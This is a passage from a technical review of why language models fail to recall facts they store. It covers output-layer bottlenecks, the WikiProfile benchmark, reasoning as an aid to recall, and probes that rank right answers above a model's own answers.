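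With $D = 2$, the three tokens can sit at equal distances around a circle of radius 1. If the hidden state points at B and has length 2, B's logit is 2 and the others' logits are −1, so B gets a probability of 0.91. The same works for A and C, and for any number of tokens on the circle, because the hidden state always extends furthest in the direction of the token it points at. Lengthening the hidden state from zero moves that token's probability smoothly from $1/V$ towards 1. Nathan Godey and Yoav Artzi of Cornell University used this construction in March 2026 to prove that a model with $D \geq 2$ can, in principle, rank any token first in any context and give it almost exactly the right probability. The bottleneck would then not affect greedy decoding.

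The proof shows only that suitable vectors exist. With 50,000 tokens on the circle, the hidden state would need a length of more than 100 million to put a token's logit one point above its neighbours'. Real models have thousands of dimensions, which leave far more room, but training chooses the vectors and could still leave a token stuck between others, as B was. Researchers searched seven language models and 143 translation models for tokens that could never have the highest logit. They found such tokens in only 13, all of them translation models, and the tokens were rare and noisy.

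Basri and Jacobs (2026), in *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens*, prove that even a random unembedding matrix can give accurate probabilities to a fairly large number of the most likely tokens at once, not just the top one. Their experiments on random and trained matrices support this. The output layer cannot set all the probabilities in a large vocabulary independently, so much of the error can fall on unlikely tokens. This error matters for sampling but hardly affects an answer produced by greedy decoding.

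### How much room ordinary text needs

Yang and colleagues believed that natural language needs a high rank. Izzo tested this by discarding the transformer but keeping the limit on hidden-state size. Izzo gave each sampled context its own list of 2,560 numbers, the length of the hidden state in the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, and freely adjusted these lists and a shared output table to fit the empirical next-token distributions. The result was far closer to those distributions than any trained Pythia model, including the one with 12 billion parameters.

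The comparison favors the low-rank fit. The fit had to match only 84,000 contexts, while a Pythia model makes about 300 billion predictions in training and has to compute each hidden state from the text. Izzo points out that the sampled contexts occur about 254 billion times in total, so the counts are based on plenty of data, but leaves open whether the low-rank fit would work as well on a larger sample of contexts. The sample also contains many easy cases. Half of its contexts are at least as predictable as a choice between two words with probabilities of about 94% and 6%, and a small output layer can represent distributions with one dominant token well.

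In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) found that trained models' predictions have a simpler structure than the output layer requires. They combined up to 10,000 opening passages with as many continuations and recorded the logits after each combination in tables. Matrices of much lower rank approximated these tables well. The output layer's limit does not explain this, because it applies only to the next token. The structure was absent at the start of training and appeared early in pretraining. The finding describes models' predictions, which may be simpler than the text they learned from.

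### The gradient on its way back

The output layer could also do harm during training. The gradient on the logits, $p - q$, has one entry for every token. To adjust the earlier layers, the training software has to pass it back through the unembedding matrix, which leaves only $D$ numbers:

$$g_h = W_U^{\top}(p - q)$$

In the one-dimensional example, suppose $h = 0$, each token has a probability of one third, and the text continues with B. The gradient on the logits is (1/3, −2/3, 1/3). The gradient on $h$ is the sum of these values multiplied by the weights −1, 0 and 1, which is zero, so the rest of the network gets no training signal from the error.

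Godey and Artzi found that 95 to 99 percent of the gradient's norm (its length) disappears at this step in five families of open models, including Llama 3 and Qwen 3. The trained output layers preserved no more of the norm than a random matrix of the same shape would.

To see whether this slows learning, they trained eight models of about two billion parameters on 11 billion tokens. All eight had the same six-layer transformer with hidden states of 4,096 numbers and a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. Only the output layer differed: it first squeezed the hidden state down to between 32 and 4,096 numbers. The model card, *Gradient Bottleneck* on Hugging Face, puts the slowdown between the widest and the narrowest at up to sixteen times. Average accuracy on six multiple-choice tests of science and common sense also rose with the width:

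| Width of the output layer | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| 32 | 42.0 |
| 128 | 46.3 |
| 512 | 49.2 |
| 1,024 | 50.4 |
| 4,096 | 50.8 |

Most of the gain comes before a width of 1,024, and current large models are wider than that.

Godey and Artzi also invented a language called SpamLang, in which every sequence is a single random token repeated 64 times. The right prediction is always the token just seen, which an output layer of ordinary width can easily express. Yet models with a fixed hidden state of 576 numbers did worse as the vocabulary grew. Godey and Artzi took this as evidence that the gradient bottleneck can make even a trivial pattern unlearnable.

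### A reply from smaller models

Murugan (2026), in *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?*, accepts the measurement but disputes the conclusion drawn from it. The part of the gradient that doesn't reach the hidden state still changes the unembedding matrix. In the one-dimensional example with $h = 1$ and B as the next token, the logit gradient is (0.090, −0.755, 0.665), and one training step with a learning rate of 1 moves the three weights to −1.090, 0.755 and 0.335. B now has the highest logit at $h = 1$. (C now has the middle weight, so with only one dimension, no value of $h$ can give it the highest logit.) When Murugan removed this part of the gradient from the output layer's updates in a small model, the validation loss rose from 2.26 to 2.89, more than under any other change in that set of experiments.

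Murugan's second objection is that a narrow output layer restricts the model's predictions as well as its gradient. To separate the two effects, he reduced the rank of the gradient sent back to the transformer without restricting the predictions or the output layer's own updates. In a model with 2.26 million parameters, halving the gradient's rank raised the loss by 0.059, while halving the rank of the output layer itself raised it by 0.180. In a smaller model that read text byte by byte, restricting the gradient accounted for 44 percent of the increase in loss at half rank and 69 percent at one-eighth rank. So restricting the gradient does harm the model, but Godey and Artzi's comparison of narrow and wide output layers overstates how much. Murugan's experiment removes gradient directions that normally reach the transformer, so it can't show whether a model would benefit from receiving the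 directions that normally don't.

A simpler flaw in SpamLang is that a sequence of 64 identical tokens counts as 64 training examples but shows the model only one symbol. Murugan calculates that, with a vocabulary of 131,072, each symbol appeared in only about 4.9 separate sequences in the original experiment. He trained a very simple model on a variant in which each symbol predicts another fixed symbol. The model reached 100 percent accuracy with 128 separate examples per symbol, but 27 percent with two examples each repeated 64 times, although the number of training positions was the same.

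In another test, Murugan added thousands of output tokens that were never correct, and the loss hardly changed. But the larger of his models is about 900 times smaller than Godey and Artzi's and was trained on just over a million tokens, so the relative sizes of these effects could be quite different in a model that people use.

### Output layers proposed in 2026

The usual remedies for the original bottleneck combine several output distributions, as Yang and colleagues did, or score words from the context separately, as Chang and colleagues did. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, revive the second idea as a way around the gradient problem. Their model has a second output layer that points at earlier positions in the text and predicts the token it finds there. The final probability is a mixture,

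$$p(v) = (1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{vocabulary}}(v) + \lambda\,p_{\text{copy}}(v)$$

where the model computes the weight $\lambda$ afresh at every position. A context has far fewer positions than the vocabulary has tokens, so more of the gradient survives on this route, up to 85 percent near the start of a text.

With 1.7 billion parameters and standard attention, the copying model reached the ordinary model's final loss 1.25 times faster, and average accuracy on seven benchmarks rose from 62.5 to 63.1 percent. Two further experiments link the gain to the gradient. Most of the gain disappeared when Godey and Artzi stopped the copying layer's gradient from reaching the rest of the network, and there was no gain in models that read bytes, whose vocabulary of 257 is smaller than the hidden state. Neither experiment is conclusive. For example, blocking the gradient also stops the network from learning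 to produce hidden states useful for copying.

The copying model also solved SpamLang at every vocabulary size, up to 512,000 tokens, where an ordinary model scored 34 percent. This doesn't settle the dispute with Murugan, because a model with a copying layer can learn one rule, "repeat the last token", and apply it to symbols it has hardly seen. It would succeed whether the gradient or a shortage of examples caused the ordinary model's errors.

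*MultiHashFormer* (Xue, Yamaguchi and Aletras, 2026) replaces the output table. Each token gets a code of three or four numbers, and the model predicts the code one number at a time. The main aim was to let the vocabulary grow without enlarging the model. At about one billion parameters, the four-number version predicted the last word of a passage correctly in 35.3 percent of cases, compared with 30.7 percent for an ordinary model of matching size. It also did better on most of the other tests. It is unclear from these scores whether the gain came from easier training, a more flexible output or the way tokens share parts of their codes.

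### What the bottleneck can explain about a wrong fact

None of these studies tests whether a model gives a false answer to a question whose true answer it encodes. But the expressive limit is a poor explanation for facts that pass the completion test. If a model reliably completes an encyclopedia passage with "Olympia", its output layer can rank Olympia first. The model uses the same layer for every prompt, so when it answers a direct question with "Seattle", the error comes from the hidden state. The argument is slightly weaker for a fact that only a probe can find, but the tokens of its answer, such as "Volvo", usually rank first in some other contexts.

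The training problem is harder to dismiss. Godey and Artzi traced the gradient for the sentence "John Wayne was born on May 26th, 1907" in GPT-2 models. After the output layer, the signal was still strongest for the token "1907", but some of the remaining signal went to nearby years. Such training could plausibly lead a model to favor the right decade strongly but the exact year only weakly. However, they examined only this sentence and did not check whether the models later got the date wrong.

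Slower learning could also leave facts half learned, or leave a model able to complete a familiar passage but not yet able to answer a question about it. Researchers could test this on the eight restricted models, because Godey and Artzi have published their weights at several stages of training. The test would count how many facts each model completes in the original context and how many of those it also gives when asked directly. If the gradient bottleneck contributes to unused knowledge, the gap between the two counts should be wider in the models with narrow output layers, even when they encode the same number of facts as the others. The models were trained on only 11 billion tokens, so they may have learned too few facts for a precise comparison.

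## Question-answering tests that separate stored facts from recalled facts

Researchers can check whether a model can use a fact it has stored by testing the fact twice, first in a passage like the one the model learned it from and then as a plain question. Calderon and colleagues did this in their WikiProfile benchmark, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and collecting about 4.5 million responses from 13 models.

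### How WikiProfile works

Calderon and colleagues took the opening paragraphs of 10,000 Wikipedia pages and had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro pick out names, dates and other details that could serve as answers. Gemini then wrote questions about them and discarded any for which a web search found more than one answer. One of the remaining facts comes from the page on Love and Money, a Scottish band that three former members of Friends Again founded with the bassist Bobby Paterson.

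Each fact has ten questions. Two are the completion and the contextual question from the original-context test described earlier, in which the model sees the page's text up to just before Paterson's name. Four are closed-book questions, asked without that text. Two of these are direct questions, meaning that the answer comes after the subject in the source text, and they ask in different words who the bassist was. The other two are reverse questions, which ask which band Paterson formed with three former members of Friends Again. The last four are multiple-choice versions of the closed-book questions, each with three plausible wrong options.

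Every model answers every question eight times. A question's grade, $g(q)$, is the share of correct responses among those that a grading model could mark as right or wrong. With $E$ for the two passage questions and $Q$ for the four closed-book questions, the rules are

$$\text{encoded:}\ \max_{q \in E} g(q) > 0.5 \qquad\qquad \text{known:}\ \min_{q \in Q} g(q) > 0.5$$

A model counts as encoding a fact if it passes either passage question, and as knowing it only if it passes all four closed-book questions. The researchers test knowledge both with and without "thinking", meaning text the model writes before its final answer. GPT-5 and the Gemini models were trained to write such text, while GPT-4.1 and Gemma 3 are only prompted to reason step by step.

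The combinations give five profiles. The table shows the percentage of facts in each for five of the models.

| Profile | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure: neither encoded nor known | 1.6 | 4.0 | 6.8 | 23.1 | 85.2 |
| Recall failure: encoded, but not known even with thinking | 10.9 | 12.2 | 17.6 | 31.6 | 13.0 |
| Recall with thinking: encoded, but known only with thinking | 14.9 | 21.5 | 17.9 | 8.6 | 0.5 |
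| Direct recall: encoded, and known without thinking | 72.2 | 61.6 | 56.6 | 36.2 | 0.9 |
| Inference without encoding: not encoded, but known with thinking | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A model could also know a fact without thinking but fail both passage questions. This happened for fewer than 0.5 percent of facts, and Calderon and colleagues attributed it to noise.

### What the models stored and what they recalled

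Gemini 3 Pro encoded 98 percent of the facts, GPT-5 encoded 95 percent, and the later GPT-5.2 encoded 92 percent. But without thinking, Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall 26 percent of all the facts despite having encoded them, and GPT-5 failed to recall 34 percent. Thinking reduced these figures to 11 and 12 percent. Calderon and colleagues conclude that recall is now the main limit on factual accuracy in frontier models, because so few facts are missing altogether.

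The high encoding rates apply to facts from the first paragraphs of Wikipedia pages. Calderon and colleagues chose facts that models were likely to have stored, so that even small models would have something to recall. The rates would presumably be much lower for facts that appear once on an obscure web page.

They also argue that making a model larger improves what it stores more than what it can access, but in the Gemma 3 family, size helped with both. Between the smallest and the largest model, encoding failures fell from 85 to 23 percent. Recall failures rose from 13 to 32 percent, but the smallest model had encoded few facts that it could fail to recall. The share of encoded facts that the models recalled directly rose from about 6 percent to 47 percent.

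### Rare facts

Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least visited fifth of pages with facts from the most visited fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5 percent of the rare facts and 99.5 percent of the popular ones, a gap of 5 points. Of the facts it encoded, it directly recalled 63.3 percent of the rare ones and 84.6 percent of the popular ones, a gap of 21 points. Earlier researchers had mostly attributed errors on rare facts to a lack of capacity to store them, but these figures suggest that large models often do store them.

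Rarity still affects storage, even though recall failures account for far more of the errors. Gemini 3 Pro was about eleven times as likely to fail to encode a rare fact as a popular one, but only 2.4 times as likely to fail to recall it. The encoding gap is small in percentage points partly because the model encoded close to 100 percent of both rare and popular facts.

### Reverse questions

Language models trained on statements of the form "A is B" often can't name A when asked about B. This is called the reversal curse. The effect is milder on WikiProfile, where GPT-5 answered both direct questions correctly for 82.9 percent of the facts it encoded and both reverse questions for 74.0 percent.

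In multiple-choice form, reverse questions were no longer harder than direct ones. They were easier for nine of the 13 models and about equally hard for the other four. Calderon and colleagues infer that the models store the association in both directions but fail to retrieve it in one.

That inference seems too strong. A multiple-choice question shows the model the answer it would otherwise have to find. With "Love and Money" on the list, the model can check whether that band's bassist was Bobby Paterson, which requires only the direct association. Some wrong options are also easy to eliminate. For example, the reverse question about Paterson lists "Friends Again" as an option but describes the founders as former members of that band.

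Recognising an answer may also take less training than producing it. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained eight open models on 150 invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. Every model learned to judge a proposed answer before it learned to give the answer. The ability to judge also declined more slowly when training moved on to unrelated facts. A fact that a model recognises but can't produce might therefore be partly learned, rather than fully stored but hard to recall.

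Models can also recognize conflicting answers as correct. When Davidson and colleagues continued training models on a changed version of a fact, the models switched to giving the new answer but still accepted the old one.

### How much the scoring rules matter

WikiProfile counts a fact as encoded if the model passes at least one of two questions asked with a passage, but as known only if it passes all four closed-book questions. These rules widen the gap between encoded and known facts. Suppose a model had a 90 percent chance of passing any question, with or without the passage, and that its results on different questions were independent. It would be counted as encoding 99 percent of facts but knowing only 66 percent, so the benchmark would show a large recall problem even though the passage made no difference. Real results on the same fact are not independent, so the rules alone would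 create a smaller gap than this.

In the published figures, GPT-5 without thinking failed in the direct direction on 17 percent of the facts it encoded and in the reverse direction on 26 percent. It failed in at least one direction on about 35 percent. These figures imply that it failed in both directions on only about 8 percent, so it could recall most of the facts it missed when asked in the other direction.

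The direct questions are the fairest to compare with the passage questions, because both ask for the same answer. GPT-5 couldn't reliably answer about one in six of the direct questions whose answers it had given when shown the passage. This is half the headline rate, but still high for a model that has stored the facts. Awkward wording is an unlikely cause, because Calderon and colleagues ran 104 statistical tests comparing the formal and conversational versions of their questions and found no significant difference.

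Changing the pass mark made little difference to the encoding result. Even when passing required a grade above 0.99, meaning that every response the grader could mark was correct, frontier models encoded nearly all the facts, although recall failures became more common.

A harder problem is that the passage may contain clues. These could help the model recall a stored fact, or narrow the possibilities enough for the model to guess the answer. Calderon and colleagues told Gemini to reject answers that a reader could guess, such as "South Africa" in a passage about an airline based in Johannesburg. But one of the acceptable examples they gave was a passage about a refurbished stadium in Athens that hosted the opening and closing ceremonies of the "first modern Olympics". A model could complete that passage from general knowledge of the Olympics without having stored anything about the stadium.

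The passages can't reveal most answers outright, since Gemma 3 1B encoded only 14 percent of the facts. But a stronger model can make better use of the same clues, and Calderon and colleagues don't report how often models guess correctly. Researchers could measure this by testing a model on Wikipedia facts about events that happened after its training ended, since any correct completions would have to be guesses or inferences.

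If the clues work mainly as reminders, that could also explain some of the hidden knowledge that probes detect. Calderon and colleagues suggest that the right prompt may elicit some facts that seem accessible only through a model's internal states.

### Why reasoning before the answer helps

In the models trained to reason, thinking recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts they had encoded but couldn't recall without it, compared with at most about 20 percent of the facts they had not encoded. Recall improved most where it was weakest without thinking. For Gemini 3 Pro, it rose by 20 points on rare facts and 11 on popular ones, and for GPT-5 it rose by 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones.

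Thinking also makes models give wrong answers about some facts that they know without it. The five profiles still count these facts as direct recall, so adding up the profiles slightly overstates how much a model knows when thinking is switched on, as Calderon and colleagues acknowledge.

A question such as where Oasis played their first gig has no intermediate steps, so it is not obvious why reasoning should help a model answer it. Reasoning might make responses more varied, so that the right answer turns up more often by chance. Models would then get more questions right occasionally but not consistently. However, Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro also became more consistent with reasoning. The Gemma 3 models with 4 billion parameters or more became less consistent when prompted to reason, so greater variety may be the main effect for them.

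Thinking might also help by letting models work out the answer from other facts, which is harder to rule out. Thinking helps much more with encoded facts, as expected if it improves recall. But inference could produce the same pattern, because a model that hasn't encoded a fact probably also lacks the related facts needed to infer it. Calderon and colleagues favour recall as the simpler explanation for questions that require only one fact.

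In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied how this recall might work. They used models whose reasoning can be switched on and off, and asked each question up to 100 times. Reasoning raised the share of questions that a model answered correctly at least once, in some cases nearly doubling it. They found no sign that reasoning helped most with complex questions, as it should have if it worked mainly by breaking questions into steps. However, only about a tenth of the questions in this comparison were complex, so the estimate is imprecise.

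Their first explanation is that writing before answering gives the model more computation, because the network runs once for every token. To test whether this helps regardless of content, they replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. The accuracy of a single answer rose from 20.6 percent without reasoning to 26.2 percent on SimpleQA Verified, a set of difficult factual questions, and from 45.7 to 55.4 percent on EntityQuestions, which uses simple templates. Including the sentence only once helped less, so the gain did not come just from switching the model into its reasoning mode. On SimpleQA Verified, the benefit grew until the filler reached about 2,000 tokens, then declined.

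Their second explanation, which they call factual priming, is that recalling related facts makes the answer easier for a model to recall. When they asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for the tenth king of Nepal with reasoning off, it gave the wrong name. With reasoning on, it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra. They then removed the statement about the tenth king from that list and supplied the rest with reasoning off, and the model still answered correctly. When they supplied filler text of the same length instead, it named the seventh king.

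On both question sets, giving the model a short list of facts from its own reasoning recovered most of the benefit of reasoning and worked considerably better than filler of similar length. The facts may help in the same way as the passages in WikiProfile, by surrounding the question with text like the text where the model first learned the answer.

The experiment doesn't fully separate recalling an answer from recognising it. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues removed statements that directly answered the question but left other mentions of the answer, so some lists may have contained the right name as a candidate. The relative importance of the two explanations is also uncertain. The researchers attribute most of the benefit to priming, and over many attempts filler did clearly worse than real reasoning. For single answers, though, ordinary reasoning averaged 27.9 and 56.9 percent on the two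 question sets in a separate analysis, only slightly above filler. If the figures from the two analyses are comparable, most of the improvement in single answers came from something other than the facts in the reasoning.

Priming can also mislead a model. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues used a version of Gemini with web search to check the facts in each piece of reasoning. On EntityQuestions, 71.1 percent of final answers were correct when all the facts were true, compared with 32.2 percent when at least one was false. Much of this gap arises because hard questions produce both more false facts and more wrong answers. The gap shrank considerably but remained when they compared attempts at the same question. A false fact might still be a symptom of poor recall rather than the cause of the wrong answer.

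Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, found that by default, reasoning models don't reason as well as they can on recall questions. Explicitly telling them to think step by step helps, though this is unnecessary in mathematics and coding. Reinforcement learning on factual questions can also improve recall, which suggests that training may make this kind of reasoning more effective.

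### Whether a high rank shows knowledge

Another test for unused knowledge checks whether the right answer ranked near the top of the model's output distribution. In *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2024) propose Hits@k, the share of questions for which the right answer appears among the $k$ most probable tokens. They report that Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, scored 17.2 percent at $k=1$ and 57.9 percent at $k=5$ on questions from DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia. Their breakdown by entity popularity gives lower scores at $k=5$, though still far above 17.2 percent, with 48.3 percent for the most popular entities, 42.4 percent for the middle group and 36.9 percent for the rarest.

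When the top 100 tokens are checked ($k=100$), the model scores about 90 percent on popular entities, but much of that could come from how Tao and colleagues count matches. A token counts if it shares three consecutive characters with the right answer, so "and" would match "Netherlands". Such accidental matches become more likely as $k$ grows. Tao and colleagues don't report how often the top tokens would match the answer to an unrelated question, which would show how many hits to expect by chance.

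The prompt also gave the model the option of answering "unsure". More than half of its responses on DBpedia were "unsure", blank or otherwise uninformative. So in many cases, the right answer would have ranked below an admission of uncertainty rather than a false answer.

Tao and colleagues removed "unsure" and similar tokens and let the model continue from the most probable token left. Llama 3 8B's accuracy rose from 9.8 to 13.6 percent on popular entities and from 5.1 to 7.6 percent on rare ones. The larger Llama 3 70B improved more, from 11.2 to 23.0 percent on popular entities. So the removed tokens had displaced some correct answers, but for the 8B model the gain was far below what Hits@5 suggests. The test tries only one alternative token, so it may miss answers that ranked third or fourth.

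Even an exact match can reflect a narrowed guess. A model that knows only that the answer is a city in Washington State might put Seattle, Spokane, Tacoma and Olympia in its top five without associating Olympia with the state government. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) tried to separate knowledge from this kind of guessing in *First-Token Cueing as a Behavioral Probe of Recall Failures in LLMs*. (Its main title, *On the Tip of the Tongue*, is the same as that of Ruscio and Thompson's paper.)

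In one test, 16 open models were given the first token of the right answer and continued from there. For English answers of two or more tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors. It corrected about two thirds of the errors where the right first token had ranked second to fifth, but fewer than a third where it had ranked below the top thousand. A model is therefore more likely to complete the answer if it ranked the first token high. But the first token is also a clue, just as someone told that the host of the 1900 Olympics begins with "P" can guess Paris.

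To control for guessing, Sok and colleagues took questions for which the first token of the right answer was not among the model's likely candidates. They gave the model either that token or a wrong one of similar probability, taken from another question with the same type of answer. A model that was only guessing should continue both with about equal confidence. The four models they tested were more confident after the right token in 60 to 67 percent of cases, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

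This suggests that the models have some knowledge beyond the type of answer required, but the effect is modest. Some of it could arise because no suitable answer begins with the wrong token, which would make even a guessing model less confident. This explanation is less likely because the preference persisted in Llama 3.1 8B when Sok and colleagues matched the types of answer more closely. When the same model had to find the right beginning itself by trying 36 possible first characters, it usually remained more confident in its own wrong answer.

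### Results from newer models

The newest models in WikiProfile are GPT-5.2 and the Gemini 3 models, and Calderon and colleagues still reported the same 13 models when they summarised the work in August 2026. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) covers newer models, including Kimi-K3, but it measures something different, using 1,094 questions that each have several documented answers. The three strongest models almost always gave at least one of these answers, but the best model with more than a trillion parameters gave all of them for only 52 percent of the questions.

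Davidson and colleagues tested recall more directly by asking GPT-5.4 for the final scores of professional basketball games. For games from around 2013, it gave the right score half the time. When they proposed scores instead, it accepted 80 percent of the correct ones and rejected 88 percent of the incorrect ones. GPT-5.4 is newer than the models in WikiProfile, but it still recognises correct answers more reliably than it produces them.

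Increasing the reasoning effort did not meaningfully improve the accuracy of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3, which seems to conflict with the large gains in the other two studies. The kind of fact may explain the difference. Davidson and colleagues used basketball scores, share prices and lottery numbers, and few related facts would help a model recall an exact number.

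## Probes that rank the right answer above the model's own answer

Davidson and colleagues found, using only GPT-5.4's responses, that it could judge proposed basketball scores more reliably than it could supply them. With an open model, researchers can also check whether the hidden states separate right answers from wrong ones better than any score taken from the output. If they do, the model has what Gekhman and colleagues call hidden knowledge.

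### From pairs of answers to a definition

For a question $q$ with right answers $R$ and plausible wrong answers $W$, the share of pairs that a scoring method $S$ orders correctly is

$$K(S) = \frac{1}{|R|\,|W|}\sum_{r \in R}\sum_{w \in W}\mathbb{1}\big[S(q,r) > S(q,w)\big]$$

The bracket is 1 if the right answer scores higher and 0 if it ties or scores lower. A stricter measure, K*, is 1 only if every right answer scores higher than every wrong one.

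Hidden knowledge of a set of facts means that some internal score $T$, which can use hidden states, has a higher average K than every external score, which can use only output probabilities:

$$\overline{K}(T) > \max_{S\ \text{external}} \overline{K}(S) + \Delta$$

The margin $\Delta$ guards against chance differences. Gekhman and colleagues set it with a significance test at the 5 percent level.

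They tried three external scores. Two of them, the answer's probability and its length-corrected probability, measure how readily the model would produce the answer. The third, P(True), measures how readily the model would accept it. The prompt shows a question with a proposed answer and asks for the letter A if the answer is correct or B if it isn't. The softmax then runs over those two letters alone:

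$$P(\text{True}) = \frac{e^{z_A}}{e^{z_A}+e^{z_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(z_A-z_B)}}$$

P(True) depends only on the gap between two logits, so ranking answers by P(True) is the same as ranking them by that gap.

The definition covers every possible external score, and no study can try them all. An internal score that beats three of them is evidence of hidden knowledge, but a better external score could still close the gap. Gekhman and colleagues used one simple linear probe as their internal score, and a better probe might widen the gap.

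### The questions, the candidates and the probe

Gekhman and colleagues took four kinds of question from EntityQuestions, a set built from the Wikidata database: who a person is married to, which company makes a product, which record label represents a musician, and who wrote a book. They chose these because each has one clear answer that is hard to guess. A question about someone's spouse has billions of possible answers, while one about a national capital has only about 200. They put about 1,700 questions to each of three models, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B.

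The difficulty of the ranking depends heavily on which wrong answers are included. Davidson and colleagues point out that "Banana" is much easier to reject as the capital of France than "London". Gekhman and colleagues therefore used the models' own answers as candidates, taking one greedy answer and 1,000 samples per question. They added the reference answer for the 64 percent of questions where the models had not produced it.

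Another model, Qwen2.5 14B, compared each candidate with the reference answer. The researchers checked 1,080 of its judgments by hand and estimated its accuracy at over 99 percent. String matching would have recognised only 19 to 40 percent of the right answers, depending on the kind of question, because it misses those worded differently from the reference.

The probe reads the hidden state after the model has processed both the question and a candidate answer. A model's right answers come mostly from familiar questions and its wrong answers mostly from unfamiliar ones, so a probe trained on both could learn to detect familiarity instead of correctness. Gekhman and colleagues avoided this by training on 2,000 separate questions that the model had answered correctly with greedy decoding. For each question, they used the greedy answer as the right example and an incorrect answer sampled at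 a temperature of 2 as the wrong one. They trained a probe for every layer and used about 200 further questions to pick the best.

K offers similar protection at the testing stage because all the candidates answer the same question, so the question's difficulty can't raise one above another. Probes that predict whether a model's own answer will be right lack this protection. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) found in *Masked by Consensus* that these probes often work about as well on a different model's hidden states.

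### Counting the pairs for the Volvo B58

For the question about the Volvo B58, two right answers and four wrong ones make eight pairs. Gemma gave "Volvo" an output probability of 0.012. That beats "BMW Group" at 0.001 and the near-zero "BMW engines" and "Stellantis", but loses to "BMW" at 0.761. "Volvo Buses" had the lowest probability of all and loses its four pairs, so K is 3/8. The same count for each score gives:

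| Score | Wrong answers that "Volvo" beats | Wrong answers that "Volvo Buses" beats | K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output probability | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 3/8 |
| Length-corrected probability | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 2/8 |
| P(True) | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 5/8 |
| Probe | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 8/8 |

Under P(True), the tie with "BMW Group" costs "Volvo Buses" its fourth win.

The result depends on which candidate answers are compared. If the comparison had included only "Volvo" and "BMW engines", all four scores would have had a K of 1. If it had included only "Volvo" and "BMW", the probe would still have had a K of 1, but the three external scores would have had a K of 0.

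### How large the gap was

The probe had a higher average K than any external score for all four kinds of question in all three models, and every difference was statistically significant. The average gap was 40 percent in relative terms. For example, if the best external score ordered half the pairs correctly, a gap of that size would mean the probe ordered 70 percent correctly.

The probe's lead over the best external score was 57 percent for Gemma but only 14 percent for Llama. P(True) was the best external score in every case, and it accounts for Llama's low figure. In Llama, the probe's lead over the other two external scores was considerably larger. Much of what Llama rarely produced could therefore still be obtained from its output if someone proposed the answer and asked whether it was correct.

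Gekhman and colleagues tested whether the better ranking was useful in practice by using different rules to pick one answer from the samples. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly.

| Rule for picking the answer | Llama | Mistral | Gemma | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 22.1 | 18.8 | 22.7 | 21.2 |
| Most frequent sample | 23.7 | 19.7 | 22.6 | 22.0 |
| Highest output probability | 23.6 | 20.0 | 23.2 | 22.3 |
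| Highest probe score | 25.4 | 22.0 | 23.7 | 23.7 |
| Highest probe score, with the true answer added | 34.5 | 33.9 | 27.6 | 32.0 |
| Perfect choice among the samples | 44.2 | 38.9 | 49.8 | 44.3 |

Selecting answers with the probe improved on greedy decoding by only 2.5 points. Gemma had the most hidden knowledge by the K measure but gained just 1.0 point, while Llama had the least and gained 3.3. K measures how often the probe scores a right answer above a wrong one, but selection succeeds only if a right answer scores highest of all. Judging by the number of answers sent to the grading model, questions about spouses had more than 200 distinct candidates on average. If a question has one right answer and it outscores 190 of 200 wrong ones, K is 0.95, but ten wrong answers still rank above it.

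Picking a right answer whenever the samples contained one would have answered 44.3 percent of the questions correctly, so the probe often missed a right answer that was among the samples. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that the models may have produced some of these answers by guessing. In 1,000 attempts, a model that does not encode which label released a record will sometimes name the right one by chance.

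### Right answers the models never produced

All 1,000 samples were wrong on 56 percent of the questions. For 9 percent of all questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had never produced it. Gekhman and colleagues also made a stricter count, which required that no sample be right in any wording and that the true answer's output probability be below 1 percent. This left 7.2 percent of questions.

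True answers that never appear in 1,000 samples are very improbable under the model. An answer with a probability of 0.003 would appear at least once 95 percent of the time, so most of the missing answers were probably rarer than that. Finding them by drawing more samples would take a lot of computation. Their absence also explains why accuracy rises from 23.7 to 32.0 percent when the true answer is added to the candidates. The higher figure shows how often the probe would choose correctly if the model's samples included the true answer, though adding it isn't a usable method because it requires knowing the answer in advance.

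Luck explains little of this, because a random ordering of some 200 candidates would put the true answer first about once in 200 questions. But the added answer is the only candidate that came from a database and not from the model, so the probe might favour it for being a complete, standard name rather than one of the odd strings that sampling sometimes produces. One could test this by adding the true answer from a similar question, such as another musician's label, to the candidates and counting how often the probe puts it first.

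Gekhman and colleagues describe these as facts that a model knows perfectly but can't generate. "Knows perfectly" means only that K* is 1, which tests whether the model recognises the right answer. A model makes one two-way decision to accept or reject a proposed answer, but to produce the answer it has to favour the right token over every other token in its vocabulary at every step. In Davidson and colleagues' experiments, models learned to recognise facts first, and more training on the same facts usually let them produce those facts too. Some never-sampled answers may therefore be only partly learned. The training loss can fall steadily throughout this period, so developers can't tell from it which facts a model recognises but can't yet produce.

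Reasoning may also help models give such answers. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues compared models with reasoning switched on and off, using the same four kinds of question, and they suggest that reasoning exposes hidden knowledge. It helped less capable models more, in relative terms. But they tested different models and trained no probes, so the study doesn't show whether reasoning recovers the particular answers that a probe would rank first.

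### What the probe might contribute itself

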